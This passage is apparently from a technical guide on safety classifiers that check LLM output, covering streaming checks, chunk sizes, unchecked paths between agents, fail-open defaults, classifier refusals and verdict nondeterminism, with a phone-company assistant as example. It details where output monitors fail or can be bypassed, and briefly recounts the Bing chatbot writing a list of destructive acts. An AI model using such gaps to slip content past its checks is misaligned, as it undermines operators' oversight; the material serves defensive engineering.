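With a slow classifier, checking each chunk can take much longer than checking once at the end. If the company prompts a general model to judge each chunk and the call takes a full second, Δ rises to 0.8 seconds and the total to 3.2 + 15 × 0.8 + 1 = 16.2 seconds, compared with 4.2 for one check at the end. The application can avoid this extra delay by using chunks of at least v × D tokens, here 50 × 1 = 50. If it divides the answer into three chunks of about 53 tokens, it finishes in 4.2 seconds and shows its first text after about 2.1.

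Yu and colleagues replayed stored answers as simulated traces and used an average check time, so their figures leave out the occasional slow call. The overlapping buffer handles slow calls better than the vendors' asynchronous modes. Both run the classifier in parallel with the generator, but the buffer withholds text until the classifier has passed it. If a check takes half a second longer than usual, the customer sees a short pause with the buffer, or an extra half second of unchecked text with an asynchronous mode.

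The extra checks also take computing time. SentGuard processes the whole prefix at each check. For an answer with 16 chunks of ten tokens, that means processing 10 + 20 + … + 160 = 1,360 tokens, or 8.5 times the length of the answer, unless the server reuses stored computation. Stopping unsafe answers early saves some of this time. In the five test sets that Yu and colleagues used, SentGuard flagged unsafe answers after processing between 5% and 27% of their tokens on average, so the generator produced between 64 and 451 fewer tokens per answer.

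### Judging an unfinished answer

A classifier that is accurate on complete answers can be inaccurate on partial ones. WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 95.4 on the complete answers in StreamSafe, a test set that Yu and colleagues built. They then revealed the same answers chunk by chunk and counted a false alarm whenever a classifier flagged a safe answer at any point. WildGuard flagged 45.15% of the safe answers, and Llama Guard 3, which had a full-answer F1 of 91.8, flagged 59.41%. StreamSafe is a difficult case because its answers include the model's reasoning before the final answer. On another test set, XSTest, WildGuard's false alarm rate was only 5.71%. Still, an operator who moves an existing classifier from full answers to chunks should measure its false alarms again.

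Developers have responded by training classifiers on unfinished text. One of these is Qwen3Guard-Stream, a version of the Qwen team's guard model that returns a judgement after every token. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) explains that its training marks the first token at which an answer becomes unsafe. Prefixes that end before that token count as safe, and those that reach it count as unsafe or controversial. The model therefore learns to recognise a violation that has already happened.

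Checking an answer token by token is somewhat less accurate than checking the complete answer. Kavumba and colleagues compiled published results for six test sets. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete answers averages an F1 of 83.6 in strict mode, while the streaming version of the same size averages 80.4.

SentGuard works with larger units. Yu and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on complete conversations, then added prefixes that ended at punctuation marks. For unsafe answers, they chose many prefixes from just before and just after the point where the violation appears. On the WildGuardTest set, a version trained only on complete answers detected 61.27% of unsafe answers within the first two chunks, while the version also trained on prefixes detected 88.73%. The second version's average F1 on complete answers was 88.7, close to Qwen3Guard's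 88.5, so training on prefixes doesn't seem to have harmed it.

Across all five test sets, SentGuard detected 90.5% of unsafe answers within two chunks and raised a false alarm at some point in 7.41% of safe ones. Averaging the paper's results for Qwen3Guard-Stream in the same way gives 69.6% and 9.3%. The SentGuard figures come from a strict setting that counts the verdict "uncertain" as unsafe.

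Kavumba and colleagues built StreamGuard to forecast. Their target for each prefix is the expected harmfulness of the answers that could follow from it, which they estimate by sampling:

v = (1/M) × (O₁ + O₂ + … + O_M)

M is the number of sampled continuations, and each O is a score between 0 and 1 that a separate guard model gives to the completed answer. In the main setup, four language models each wrote four continuations of a prefix, so M was 16. The team used these averages as training targets. When StreamGuard is in use, it reads the prefix once and predicts the value without sampling any continuations.

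For example, the phone company's generator might have written "As a long-standing customer, you are entitled to". If 4 of 16 continuations go on to promise a discount that doesn't exist and the other 12 correctly describe the customer's contract, the target is 4/16 = 0.25. A boundary detector should pass this prefix, because it contains nothing wrong yet. A forecaster estimates the risk, and the company has to decide what to do about it. If the company stops every answer at this prefix, it blocks three good answers for each false promise it prevents. This tradeoff is unavoidable because the generator picks tokens randomly, so the same prefix can lead to either result and no classifier can predict which.

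On the six test sets, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard averaged an F1 of 81.9, which is 1.5 points above Qwen3Guard-Stream and 1.7 below the version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete answers. Kavumba and colleagues also measured timing on 813 unsafe answers in which annotators had marked the sentence where the violation begins. They counted a stop as on time if it came before the end of that sentence.

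| 8-billion-parameter model | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms on safe XSTest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict mode | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard has a small advantage. An alternative version, which labelled each prefix by its worst continuation instead of the average, stopped answers earlier. It raised the on-time share to 95.1%, but it also raised false alarms from 4.5% to 6.8% and lowered the average F1 to 79.0.

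Even an "on time" detection may come too late if the application displays each token immediately, because the customer may have read most of the offending sentence before it ends. Both classifiers in the timing test count an answer as unsafe only after two unsafe judgements in a row, which suppresses brief false alarms but lets at least one more token through. Each judgement takes only 2.4 to 9.5 ms, so the application could hold each token until the classifier has judged it, with little visible delay.

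These results probably overstate how well the classifiers would do on a customer-service assistant. Yu and colleagues count chunks from the start of the answer, and in 91% of the answers in the timing test the violation begins in the first sentence, as is typical when a model has agreed to a harmful request. The phone company's assistant is more likely to write four correct sentences about the bill and then add a wrong promise in the fifth. A high detection rate within the first two chunks is little evidence of how well a classifier would catch that promise. SentGuard and StreamGuard also have not been compared directly, since neither team tested the other's model.

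### What small chunks lose

Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the manual page for a gateway that forwards text to AWS for checking, notes that checking text in small chunks allows quicker rejection but may need more calls than checking it in large ones. For agents on Bedrock, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks once the developer has turned streaming on. At that interval, the bill explanation would need 13 checks.

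Fifty characters are often less than a sentence. "You can cancel your contract at any time without a" is exactly 50 characters long, and a strict classifier might block it because it looks like the start of a false promise. The rest of the sentence might be "fee once the minimum term has ended", which would make it correct. The classifier can also make the opposite error and miss an account number that is split between two chunks, because each chunk contains only a short run of digits that doesn't look like an account number.

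Cutting at punctuation helps, but the resulting chunks aren't always whole sentences. Yu and colleagues' method for SentGuard also cuts at commas, which is why its chunks average only ten tokens. It makes no exception for decimal numbers, web addresses or program code, so it would split €40.50 after the decimal point.

An application can recover some of the lost meaning by sending the classifier the customer's question and all of the answer so far, as SentGuard does. A developer who uses a vendor's streaming check should find out whether the classifier receives the earlier text or only the newest chunk, because a classifier that receives only the newest chunk can pass every part of an answer that it would have blocked as a whole.

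Even a classifier that reads the whole prefix can't take back a chunk that the application has already released. Suppose the assistant writes three sentences about another customer, mentioning first a street, then a recent move, then a surname. The sentences identify the person only when combined. The classifier can block the third, but the user has already seen the first two. If the generator had written the surname first, the classifier would have had to detect the problem at the street. An application that holds the answer until it is complete can withhold all three sentences.

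For this reason, some policies need the full answer. A rule against insults works well on single sentences, but a rule that an explanation must mention the cancellation fee can't work on a partial answer, because the fee may come in the next sentence. The phone company could stream answers under the first kind of rule and hold any answer that discusses contracts or prices. The hold would last about three seconds for a short answer but 20 seconds for one of 1,000 tokens, so it would make sense to keep these answers short. Tool calls should always wait for a complete verdict, for the reasons given earlier.

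### What removing displayed text does not repair

Applications that show streamed text before checking it often try to remove the text if the check finds a violation. Microsoft recommends this for its asynchronous filter, but the developer has to build the removal step. The service can end the stream and report which characters the filter's result covers, but it can't delete text from a customer's screen. If the app ignores the signal, the text stays there.

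Removing the text keeps it out of the conversation that the customer sees later, but it only helps customers who haven't already read it, because they looked away or read slowly. In February 2023, Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, had a conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The chatbot wrote a list of destructive acts, then a generic error message replaced it. Roose had already read the list, and his newspaper published an account of it.

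The text may already have been saved in a screenshot, read aloud by a screen reader, or received by another program before the signal to remove it comes. A user who wants the forbidden content only has to record the stream, so removal offers almost no protection against deliberate misuse. If the application deletes the text from the screen but leaves it in the conversation history it sends to the generator, the next answer can also repeat or build on it.

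Some consequences come from showing the answer at all. Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over its models' output, but warns that this protection might not cover material that the asynchronous filter flags after it has been shown. If the assistant shows another customer's address, the company has disclosed it, even if it appears only briefly.

Stopping an answer partway can create an error, even if every chunk shown has passed the check. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* tells developers to expect incomplete content when a filter ends a stream. If the assistant writes "We will refund the €40" and the classifier blocks the next chunk, which contains the conditions, the customer sees an unconditional promise that the full answer didn't make. The application should replace the whole answer with a clear notice that it has withdrawn the message, and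 correct any specific claim the customer may have read. In this case, "Please ignore the refund amount shown above, because we have not approved a refund" is more useful than a blank space.

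## Making sure that everything delivered has been checked

An application that holds each answer until the classifier approves it protects customers only if the classifier checks the whole answer and returns a verdict. A developer can add a feature whose text skips the check, and a check can time out or return something the application can't use.

### Listing every path

Suppose the phone company has split its assistant into two agents, each a generator with its own instructions and tools. A triage agent reads the customer's first message and hands the conversation to a billing agent, which answers the question and can issue refunds. To find the gaps, the company can start at the exits and search its code for every place that shows text to a person or runs a tool. It then follows each exit back to the text that feeds it, and writes down which check reads that text. For this assistant, the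 list might look like this:

| Path | Check that reads it | What no check reads |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message to the triage agent | Input check | Earlier messages, if the check takes only the latest |
| Triage agent's summary to the billing agent | None | The whole summary |
| Help page to the billing agent | None | The whole page |
| Refund call to the payment system | Tool check | The order record, unless the application attaches it |
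| Billing agent's answer to the chat window | Output check | Nothing |
| The same answer by email | Output check | The subject line, which a separate model call writes |
| Refund tool's error message to the chat window | None | The whole message |

Some gaps can be closed without another classifier. The company can replace the tool's error message with a fixed sentence and give every email the subject "Your question about your bill". This removes two paths for unchecked text and adds no cost per request.

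The list has to reflect what each check covers, which can be less than its name suggests. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, developers attach input and output checks to individual agents. According to OpenAI's *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of the SDK's guardrails guide, an input check runs only if its agent is the first in the workflow, and an output check runs only if its agent produces the final output. The phone company might attach a strict input check to the billing agent because that agent can pay out money, but the check would never run, since every conversation starts with the triage agent. Similarly, an output check on the triage agent wouldn't run when the billing agent writes the reply.

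For workflows like this one, OpenAI recommends tool checks, which don't depend on an agent's position. But these checks don't cover the handoff from one agent to the next, and developers currently can't attach them directly to an agent they've turned into a tool for another agent.

Other products check only some of the text. According to an older page from Microsoft, the input filter on Azure OpenAI checked only the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If the developer tagged retrieved documents, an optional filter could search them for hidden instructions, but not for those four kinds of harm. By default, Kong's policy for its gateway checks only inputs, so answers go out unchecked until the operator changes a setting. An operator who sees blocked requests in the log could easily assume that the policy checks answers too.

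The list should also record whether each check can block anything. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes a service that an application can call at any step of an agent's work. The service returns severity and confidence scores but blocks nothing, so the application's code has to act on the scores. Kong has a similar mode for testing new rules, which logs violations but lets them through. If the operator forgets to switch it off after the test, customers will receive material that the check has correctly flagged. In OpenAI's guardrails library, a violation normally raises an error. OpenAI's *Tripwires* explains that developers can suppress this error and inspect the results themselves, but the library then returns the answer even if a check has flagged it.

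A check can also fail to run when its settings suggest it should. In *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, Klymok (2025) reported attaching a content filter to a model on Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, then trying to trigger every filter category through an agent that used the model. The agent answered as if there were no filter. A moderator replied that the filter worked in direct tests of the model but might not be applied consistently when an agent called it, and suggested calling Microsoft's content safety service separately in the meantime. This is one user's report with a tentative explanation, but it shows why testing the model alone isn't enough.

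The phone company can test every path on the list by adding an invented word to the policy as forbidden, then sending that word along each path. If the word reaches the customer or the tool, either no check ran on it or nothing acted on the verdict. The test shows little about how well the classifier judges real violations, but it takes only minutes and the company can repeat it after every release.

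### Text that changes after the check

An application may still edit an answer after the classifier has passed it. Suppose the billing agent writes its draft in English, the classifier passes it, and another model call translates it into Turkish. The translation is newly generated text, so it can turn "you may be eligible for a refund" into "you will receive a refund". A template causes a similar problem if the classifier reads "We will refund [amount]" and the application then inserts the wrong amount.

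The simplest remedy is to run the output check last, after translation, formatting and the insertion of any data. The application can then store a hash of the approved text and compare it with a hash of the text it is about to send, which would reveal any change, even an extra space.

Moving the check after translation can make the classifier less accurate. Microsoft's older page lists eight languages in which it had trained and tested the harm filters, and warns that quality might vary in others. Turkish isn't among the eight. The phone company could check both the original and the translation, or have staff translate a set of standard answers in advance.

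### Context that only the generator has read

A classifier can receive a complete answer and still lack the information to judge it. For example, a customer asks, "If I cancel today, do I have to pay for the remaining months?" and the assistant answers, "No, you don't." The answer alone looks harmless. Given the question as well, the classifier can recognise a promise about fees, but it needs the contract to check whether the promise is true.

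Developers can usually choose how much context to send to the classifier. Kong's policy can send only the user's content or the full exchange, including the system's instructions and the assistant's messages. In the Agents SDK, an output check can also receive the other items the agent generated in the same turn. OpenAI suggests using these when the final output isn't enough for a decision.

Sending everything to the classifier has a drawback, because added documents can change its verdict. For harmful requests with added Wikipedia passages, She and colleagues found that verdicts changed about 11% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 3% to 24% across models. Llama Guard 4 had the highest rate, and about 90% of its changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

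The length of the added text doesn't seem to be the main reason verdicts changed. A single passage changed many verdicts, and adding as many as ten changed few more. Randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts, though less often than relevant ones for most of the models that judged answers.

She and her colleagues also tested acceptable requests that classifiers often block by mistake. The passages changed about 14% of those verdicts, but only a third of the changes were for the worse. Encyclopedia text seems to make classifiers more likely to answer "safe", which corrects some false alarms but also makes them miss some violations.

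Telling the classifier to ignore the documents didn't solve the problem. It reduced the number of changed verdicts in all five models when they judged answers, but in only three when they judged requests. For requests, a larger share of the remaining changes went from right to wrong in four of the five models. Having the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models reason at length reduced changes by only about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for answers.

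A developer can expose an application to this effect without choosing to. A gateway between the application and the model receives the request after the application has added its documents. If the developer put those documents in the user's message, even a setting that sends only user content will include them.

The phone company could reasonably give each rule only the context it needs. It can check for insults or dangerous advice using the question and the answer, without the help pages, and use a separate check to compare promises about fees with the contract. The company should test both checks on its own documents, since billing records may affect a classifier differently from Wikipedia text.

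### When the check returns no verdict

If Azure OpenAI's filtering system is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering, according to Microsoft's current overview. The service returns the generated text with the normal success code, HTTP 200. The only sign that the text wasn't filtered is an error object inside the field "content_filter_results", with the code "content_filter_error".

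Microsoft advises developers to check that this error object is absent. The field that gives the reason the answer ended isn't enough to detect the problem, because in Microsoft's example it holds "length", as it could for an answer that had passed the filter. The older page names the error field "content_filter_result", without the final "s", so developers should compare their code with a real response.

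OpenAI's guardrails library fails open by default because the setting raise_guardrail_errors is false unless the developer changes it, according to OpenAI's *Quickstart*. OpenAI gives an invalid model name as an example of a failure that then counts as "not triggered". A misspelled model name in the configuration could therefore disable a check for every request until somebody noticed. OpenAI calls the default mode "fail-safe" and the strict alternative "fail-secure", so a developer who chooses by name could pick the wrong one.

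A true-or-false value can't distinguish "the classifier found nothing wrong" from "the classifier didn't run", so an application should store "no usable result" as a separate value and deliver only on an explicit pass. Code that instead delivers anything the classifier didn't block fails open whenever something unexpected happens. A developer can still let some unchecked items through, but should limit that exception to specific failures and paths.

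The right exception depends on how much harm a leak would do. In the table below, minor harm means something like an off-topic recipe, and serious harm means making a wrong payment, disclosing another customer's data or giving dangerous advice.

| Failure | Result if it fails open | Result if it fails closed | Default for minor harm | Default for serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Customer gets an unchecked answer | Customer waits, then gets an apology | Try again once, then pass and log | Try again once, then block |
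| Service error | All answers go unchecked during the outage | The assistant stops answering | Pass briefly, then use fixed answers | Block and offer a member of staff |
| Malformed output | A verdict of "block" may be lost | Some good answers are lost | Ask again, then pass and log | Ask again, then block |
| Refusal to judge | Sensitive material may go through | Legitimate sensitive questions get no answer | Use another classifier, then block | Send to a person |
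| Truncated input | The unread part goes through | Long answers are lost | Split the text and check every part | Same, and block if any part stays unread |

Retrying the check is appropriate here because the first call returned no verdict. Repeating a check that returned "block" would give an unacceptable item another chance to pass.

A timeout may affect just one long draft, and a second attempt or a slightly longer limit can help. A service outage affects every request at once, and immediate retries only add to the load. During an outage, the company can keep parts of the assistant running, for example by showing fixed help pages while refunds wait for staff.

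Malformed output includes a verdict that the classifier never finished writing. If the reply stops in the middle of the "flagged" field and the application treats a missing field as false, it lets through content that the classifier would have blocked. In one comparison, researchers set the smaller gpt-oss model to reason at length. It used up its token limit while reasoning in about 20% of cases and never gave a final judgement, so they left it out of the comparison. Raising the token limit would presumably help, as would using a classifier like Llama Guard that writes its verdict first.

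Truncated input is harder to detect because the classifier still returns an ordinary verdict. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, clipped each text to its first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters before judging it. This would leave out the middle 4,000 characters of a 10,000-character answer, and they acknowledge that harmful content there could go undetected. An application can avoid truncation by checking each text's length against the classifier's limit and splitting longer texts into overlapping parts. Added context also counts towards the limit. In the tests by She and colleagues, most requests with eight or more passages were too long for Llama Guard 2.

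### When the classifier refuses to judge

General-purpose models have usually had safety training, which can lead them to refuse to assess harmful text. The application then receives a refusal instead of a verdict. If its code searches the reply for the word "unsafe" and doesn't find it, the text passes the check.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured how often this happened in a research setting. They attacked two language models protected by various defences and used another model to grade whether the answers were harmful. The grader declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses (3%). They sent those 240 to a second grader from a different developer, which judged them all and rated 167 (about 70%) harmful. A human annotator reviewed 197 of the 240 and agreed with the second grader on 77% of them.

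Counting the refusals as safe would have understated the main attack's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence that let answers through to the grader. With no defence, the rate would have fallen from 74% to 66%. The guard model's result would have stayed at 3%, because it blocked nearly all the attacks before an answer reached the grader. The mistake would therefore have made the weak defences look better than they were and closer to the guard model.

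These figures come from deliberate attacks, so we can't use them to predict what share of refusals would hide a violation in a phone company's traffic. Even in this experiment, a refusal was only a weak sign of harm, and mostly meant that nobody had judged the item yet. Under the main attack, 77% of the responses that the grader declined to judge were harmful (152 of 197), while the attack succeeded in about 73% of all attempts against the setups without the guard model.

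For a customer-service assistant, many of the messages the classifier refuses to assess would probably be legitimate, such as a customer's report of threats received by text message. Blocking them all would deny help to people who need it, so the table suggests having another classifier or a person check them. The second classifier should come from a different model family if possible, since a similar model may refuse the same messages.

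### What happens when 1% of checks time out

The earlier estimate of 200 leaks a day assumed that the classifier misses 10% of 2,000 unacceptable drafts and that every check returns a verdict. Now suppose that 1% of checks time out, equally often for acceptable and unacceptable drafts, and that the application doesn't retry them.

If the application fails open, 20 of the 2,000 unacceptable drafts go out unchecked. The classifier judges the other 1,980 and misses 198, for a total of 218 leaks. If the application fails closed, only the 198 missed drafts leak, but the application also blocks 1% of the 98,000 acceptable drafts.

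| | Leaks a day | Acceptable drafts blocked by timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| No timeouts | 200 | 0 |
| 1% time out, fail open | 218 | 0 |
| 1% time out, fail closed | 198 | 980 |

With t for the share of checks that time out and m for the classifier's miss rate, the miss rate of an application that fails open is:

effective miss rate = t + (1 − t) × m

The effective miss rate here is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 10.9%. The classifier's errors cause about ten times as many leaks as the timeouts, so this company would gain more from a better classifier than from a stricter timeout rule. As the classifier improves, timeouts cause a larger share of the leaks. If the classifier's miss rate were 1%, the same timeouts would almost double the effective rate, to 1.99%.

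When checks time out, failing closed blocks 49 acceptable drafts for every unacceptable one it stops. That isn't worthwhile if the unacceptable drafts contain lasagna recipes, but it may be if they contain other customers' addresses. Holding refunds is much less of a burden. If the assistant proposes 500 refunds a day, a 1% timeout rate leaves five for staff to review. The company can therefore let simple answers through after a timeout and still hold every refund.

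The calculation depends on timeouts being unrelated to content, and they may not be. Long drafts take longer to check and have more room for a wrong promise. If 10% of the unacceptable drafts timed out, the effective miss rate would be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 19%, or 380 leaks a day, even if the overall timeout rate stayed near 1%. A user who learns that certain messages go unchecked could also send more of them. The company should therefore limit message length and measure timeouts separately for items it later finds unacceptable.

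An average of 1% can also hide an outage. With even traffic, the application handles about 4,167 drafts during a one-hour classifier outage, including 83 unacceptable ones. Normally about 8 of those would leak, but all 83 do if the application fails open.

### Keeping failed checks in the records

The same failures can distort an operator's tests of its classifier. Latif and colleagues had their judge grade each of a set of saved answers five times to check its consistency. Their script recorded failed calls to the judge as "safe". They note that this could make the models look safer than they were, but they didn't save the number of errors, so readers can't tell whether it affected the result.

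The same team used the opposite rule in training. When a judge call failed, the model received no reward, as if it had given the worst possible answer. This prevented the model from earning a reward for an unjudged answer. Neither rule is right for measuring a classifier, because each treats a failed call as a judgement about the answer.

It is better to keep failures as a separate category and report the range of results, from counting them all as safe to counting them all as harmful. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this for refusals. Without any defence, the main attack succeeded in 66% of attempts if every refusal counted as safe and in 75% if every refusal counted as harmful. With a range that wide, the operator needs to resolve the unjudged cases before comparing classifiers.

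In live traffic, the phone company can compare the number of generated answers delivered each day with the number of passes in the log. If the application delivered 95,000 answers and the log contains 94,000 passes, at least 1,000 answers reached customers without a pass. The number may be higher, because some answers that passed may never have been delivered. Matching each delivered answer to its verdict by digest gives the exact number and identifies the answers, so the company can trace each one to a timeout, a later edit or a path missing from its list.

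## Measuring whether the model and the classifier repeat themselves

Suppose a customer complains that the phone company's assistant promised her a discount that doesn't exist. The log contains the answer and a record that the output classifier passed it. An engineer resubmits the same text to the classifier, which now blocks it, although nobody has changed the policy or the model. The engineer can't tell from two calls whether the first pass was a rare accident or the classifier passes this text half the time.

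The generator can vary in the same way. Developers often set the temperature of both models to 0 to prevent this, but some variation remains.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

At temperature 0, the software picks the token with the highest logit at every step, which is called greedy decoding. It repeats its choices only if it computes the same logits each time. Each logit comes from very long sums, and because computers round as they add, the order of the additions can change the total.

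A computer that keeps three significant digits can get different totals for 1.00 and four values of 0.004, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 1.00, every step gives 1.004, which it rounds back to 1.00, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the small values first, it gets 0.016, and the total of 1.016 rounds to 1.02. Suppose this total is the logit of the token "may", the token "will" has a logit of 1.01, and the generator picks the token with the higher logit. It writes "you will receive a refund" when the total is 1.00 and "you may receive a refund" when it is 1.02. Real chips work in binary and usually keep more digits while summing, so the differences are much smaller and matter only when two tokens are almost tied.

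The order changes because a server processes many requests together in a batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the fast routines for these sums add numbers in an order that depends on the shape of the data, which in turn depends on what else is in the batch. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. The arithmetic involves no chance, but the application cannot control the other traffic.

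*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows the effect on a single prompt, run through Qwen3-8B at temperature 0 in five situations: alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical prompts, and as one request among 128 different ones. Four outputs were identical, but the one from the batch of 8 differed from the others starting at the 58th token. One prompt is enough to prove that this can happen, but not to estimate how often.

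One changed token can alter the rest of the answer. When Alotaibi and Ahmed compared responses that had changed between two greedy runs, the median pair matched for the first 448 characters, then continued in different but equally coherent ways. A split at that point would leave most of the phone company's 640-character bill explanation unchanged, but the sentence about the refund could still differ.

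*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes how to remove this cause with batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, and a batch-invariant one adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. These kernels are somewhat slower because they can't use the fastest order for each batch. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, have since added batch-invariant modes that the operator has to switch on. A company that calls another company's hosted model can use such a mode only if the provider offers it.

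### How often the generator's answer changes

Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 700 prompts through their test setups a second time at temperature 0, without changing a character, and 6.3% of the responses changed. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which tests when models refuse requests, found far more variation. Only 12% to 58% of responses were identical in a second greedy run, depending on the model and the test.

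Length may explain part of this range, because each extra token is another chance for two runs to diverge. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of differing. A 160-token answer would then stay the same in about 85% of reruns (0.999^160), and a 5,000-token answer in about 0.7%. The real chance varies from token to token, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly small chances accumulate.

Two answers can differ in wording without differing in any way that matters under the policy. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, the decision to refuse changed between runs for only 1.0% to 4.3% of items. The changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out, so anyone who looked only at the study's summary measure, which never moved by more than 0.010 between runs, would have concluded that the model was repeating itself.

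The changes don't always cancel out. Latif and colleagues evaluated several retrained versions of one model twice at temperature 0, with the same recorded settings, and the two runs ranked the versions differently. One version's rate of unsafe responses was 3.0 percentage points above the original model's in the first run and 5.5 points below it in the second. A team that ran the test only once could have rejected or adopted that version depending on which result it got.

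Tool calls vary too. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) reports on three models using tools at temperature 0, including 180 pairs of runs with identical prompts. The raw output matched in 100 pairs and differed in 80, with 43 of those differing from the first step. Some runs reached the same tools by another route, and others left out the wrapper that marks text as a tool call. In the phone company's application, the same request could lead to a refund proposal on one run and only a sentence about a refund on the next.

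Raising the temperature adds much more variation. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four small models at four temperatures, using five random seeds (the starting numbers for the software's random draws) at each temperature. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label changed at least once across the 20 combinations of temperature and seed for 32% of the requests. When a different model did the labelling, the share was 27.3%.

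Some of these changes are only between refusal and partial help. Larsen found that 24.9% of requests changed label on average across the four models. Counting partial help as compliance reduced that to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal reduced it to 11.4%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests that changed label across the five seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

Larsen's 32% is not comparable with the 6.3% that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured. One figure counts labels and the other counts texts, and Larsen's counts any change among 20 responses, while theirs compares two. If a request gets an unusual label in 5% of responses, a pair of responses will differ 9.5% of the time, but a set of 20 will contain at least one unusual label 64% of the time. A report of "flips" is hard to interpret unless it gives the number of repetitions.

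Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. The unstable requests were mostly ones where the rule itself is unclear. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89.3% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The phone company's generator will probably vary more on requests for goodwill credits, where staff also disagree, than on requests for another customer's address.

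### How often the classifier's verdict changes

A classifier can reasonably return different verdicts on different drafts, so to measure the classifier alone, a tester has to send it exactly the same input again. A changed verdict on identical input is a same-call flip, which neither the generator nor the policy can have caused.

Alotaibi and Ahmed report the largest such count, from 6,474 pairs of calls with identical prompts. They used a general model at temperature 0, with its version fixed, to score responses against a written rubric. The score changed in 17.6% of pairs, but the final label, which depends on whether the score passes a threshold, changed in 4.7%. This grader assessed the results afterwards and wasn't one of the defences, so these rates are better evidence about general models prompted to judge than about guard models.

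Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, made the same measurement on several models. Each classifier used a written policy to judge whether records of an agent's actions were safe or unsafe, judging each record three times at temperature 0. The share of pairs of verdicts on the same record that differed ranged from 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.6-sol, a larger model, still had a rate of 6.3%.

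A verdict built from several answers changes more often than any one of them. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to classify samples of model reasoning, then repeated 200 of the classifications at the provider's default settings. For each sample, GPT-5-mini judged whether the reasoning contained a false statement and whether the conclusion followed. On repetition, 16 of the 200 answers to the first question changed, as did 21 of the answers to the second. The final label, which combined the two answers, changed for 37 samples, or 18.5%. If the two answers changed independently, 1 − 0.92 × 0.895 = 17.7% of labels would change, close to the measured rate. The same arithmetic applies to any check that blocks a draft if it breaks one of several rules, although the task in this paper wasn't a safety check.

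The totals in that experiment again understated how many answers changed. The judge found that the conclusion followed in 52 samples the first time and 43 the second, a net difference of 9, but 21 answers had changed.

A judge's flip rate also depends on the texts it labels, so a rate measured on one model's responses can be badly wrong for another's. Larsen looked at requests for which a model had written five identical responses at temperature 0, so any difference in the labels had to come from the judge. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku at its default temperature of 1.0, gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such requests to Llama 3.1 8B (0.2%) and for 9 of 154 to Qwen 2.5 7B (5.8%).

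All of these judges were general models. A guard model whose score comes from a single token should flip less often, provided the application compares the score with a threshold and doesn't sample the verdict. If rounding shifts the difference between the logits of "safe" and "unsafe" by 0.01, the score moves by at most 0.0025. With a threshold of 0.5, only items that score between 0.4975 and 0.5025 can flip. This limit doesn't apply to a general model that writes an explanation before its verdict, because rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks in the first sentence, and that can lead to a different explanation and verdict.

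### When only the wording changes

Policies change more often than models do. A manager tidies up the text, or moves the exceptions into their own section, and expects the verdicts to stay the same. If a verdict changes although the meaning of the policy hasn't, it is a wording flip, and the tester has to separate it from the flips that would have happened anyway. Weng and colleagues do this by subtraction:

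excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after rewording − share that change when the same prompt is repeated

Another model rewrote a safety policy in several ways. Three annotators compared the versions on six points, such as the strength of each duty and the list of exceptions, and accepted a rewrite as equivalent only if all three agreed on every point. The table gives the excess for three kinds of rewriting.

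| Classifier | Same prompt repeated | Excess: sentences restructured | Excess: words replaced | Excess: exceptions moved to the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% |

A negative excess means that rewording changed slightly fewer verdicts than plain repetition did, by chance. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash gave the most consistent verdicts on repeated calls but were clearly sensitive to wording. The OpenAI models often changed their verdicts on repeated calls, but hardly more often after a rewrite. A team that tested only repeated calls could easily have chosen Gemini Flash for its stability and then changed many verdicts with an edit it thought harmless.

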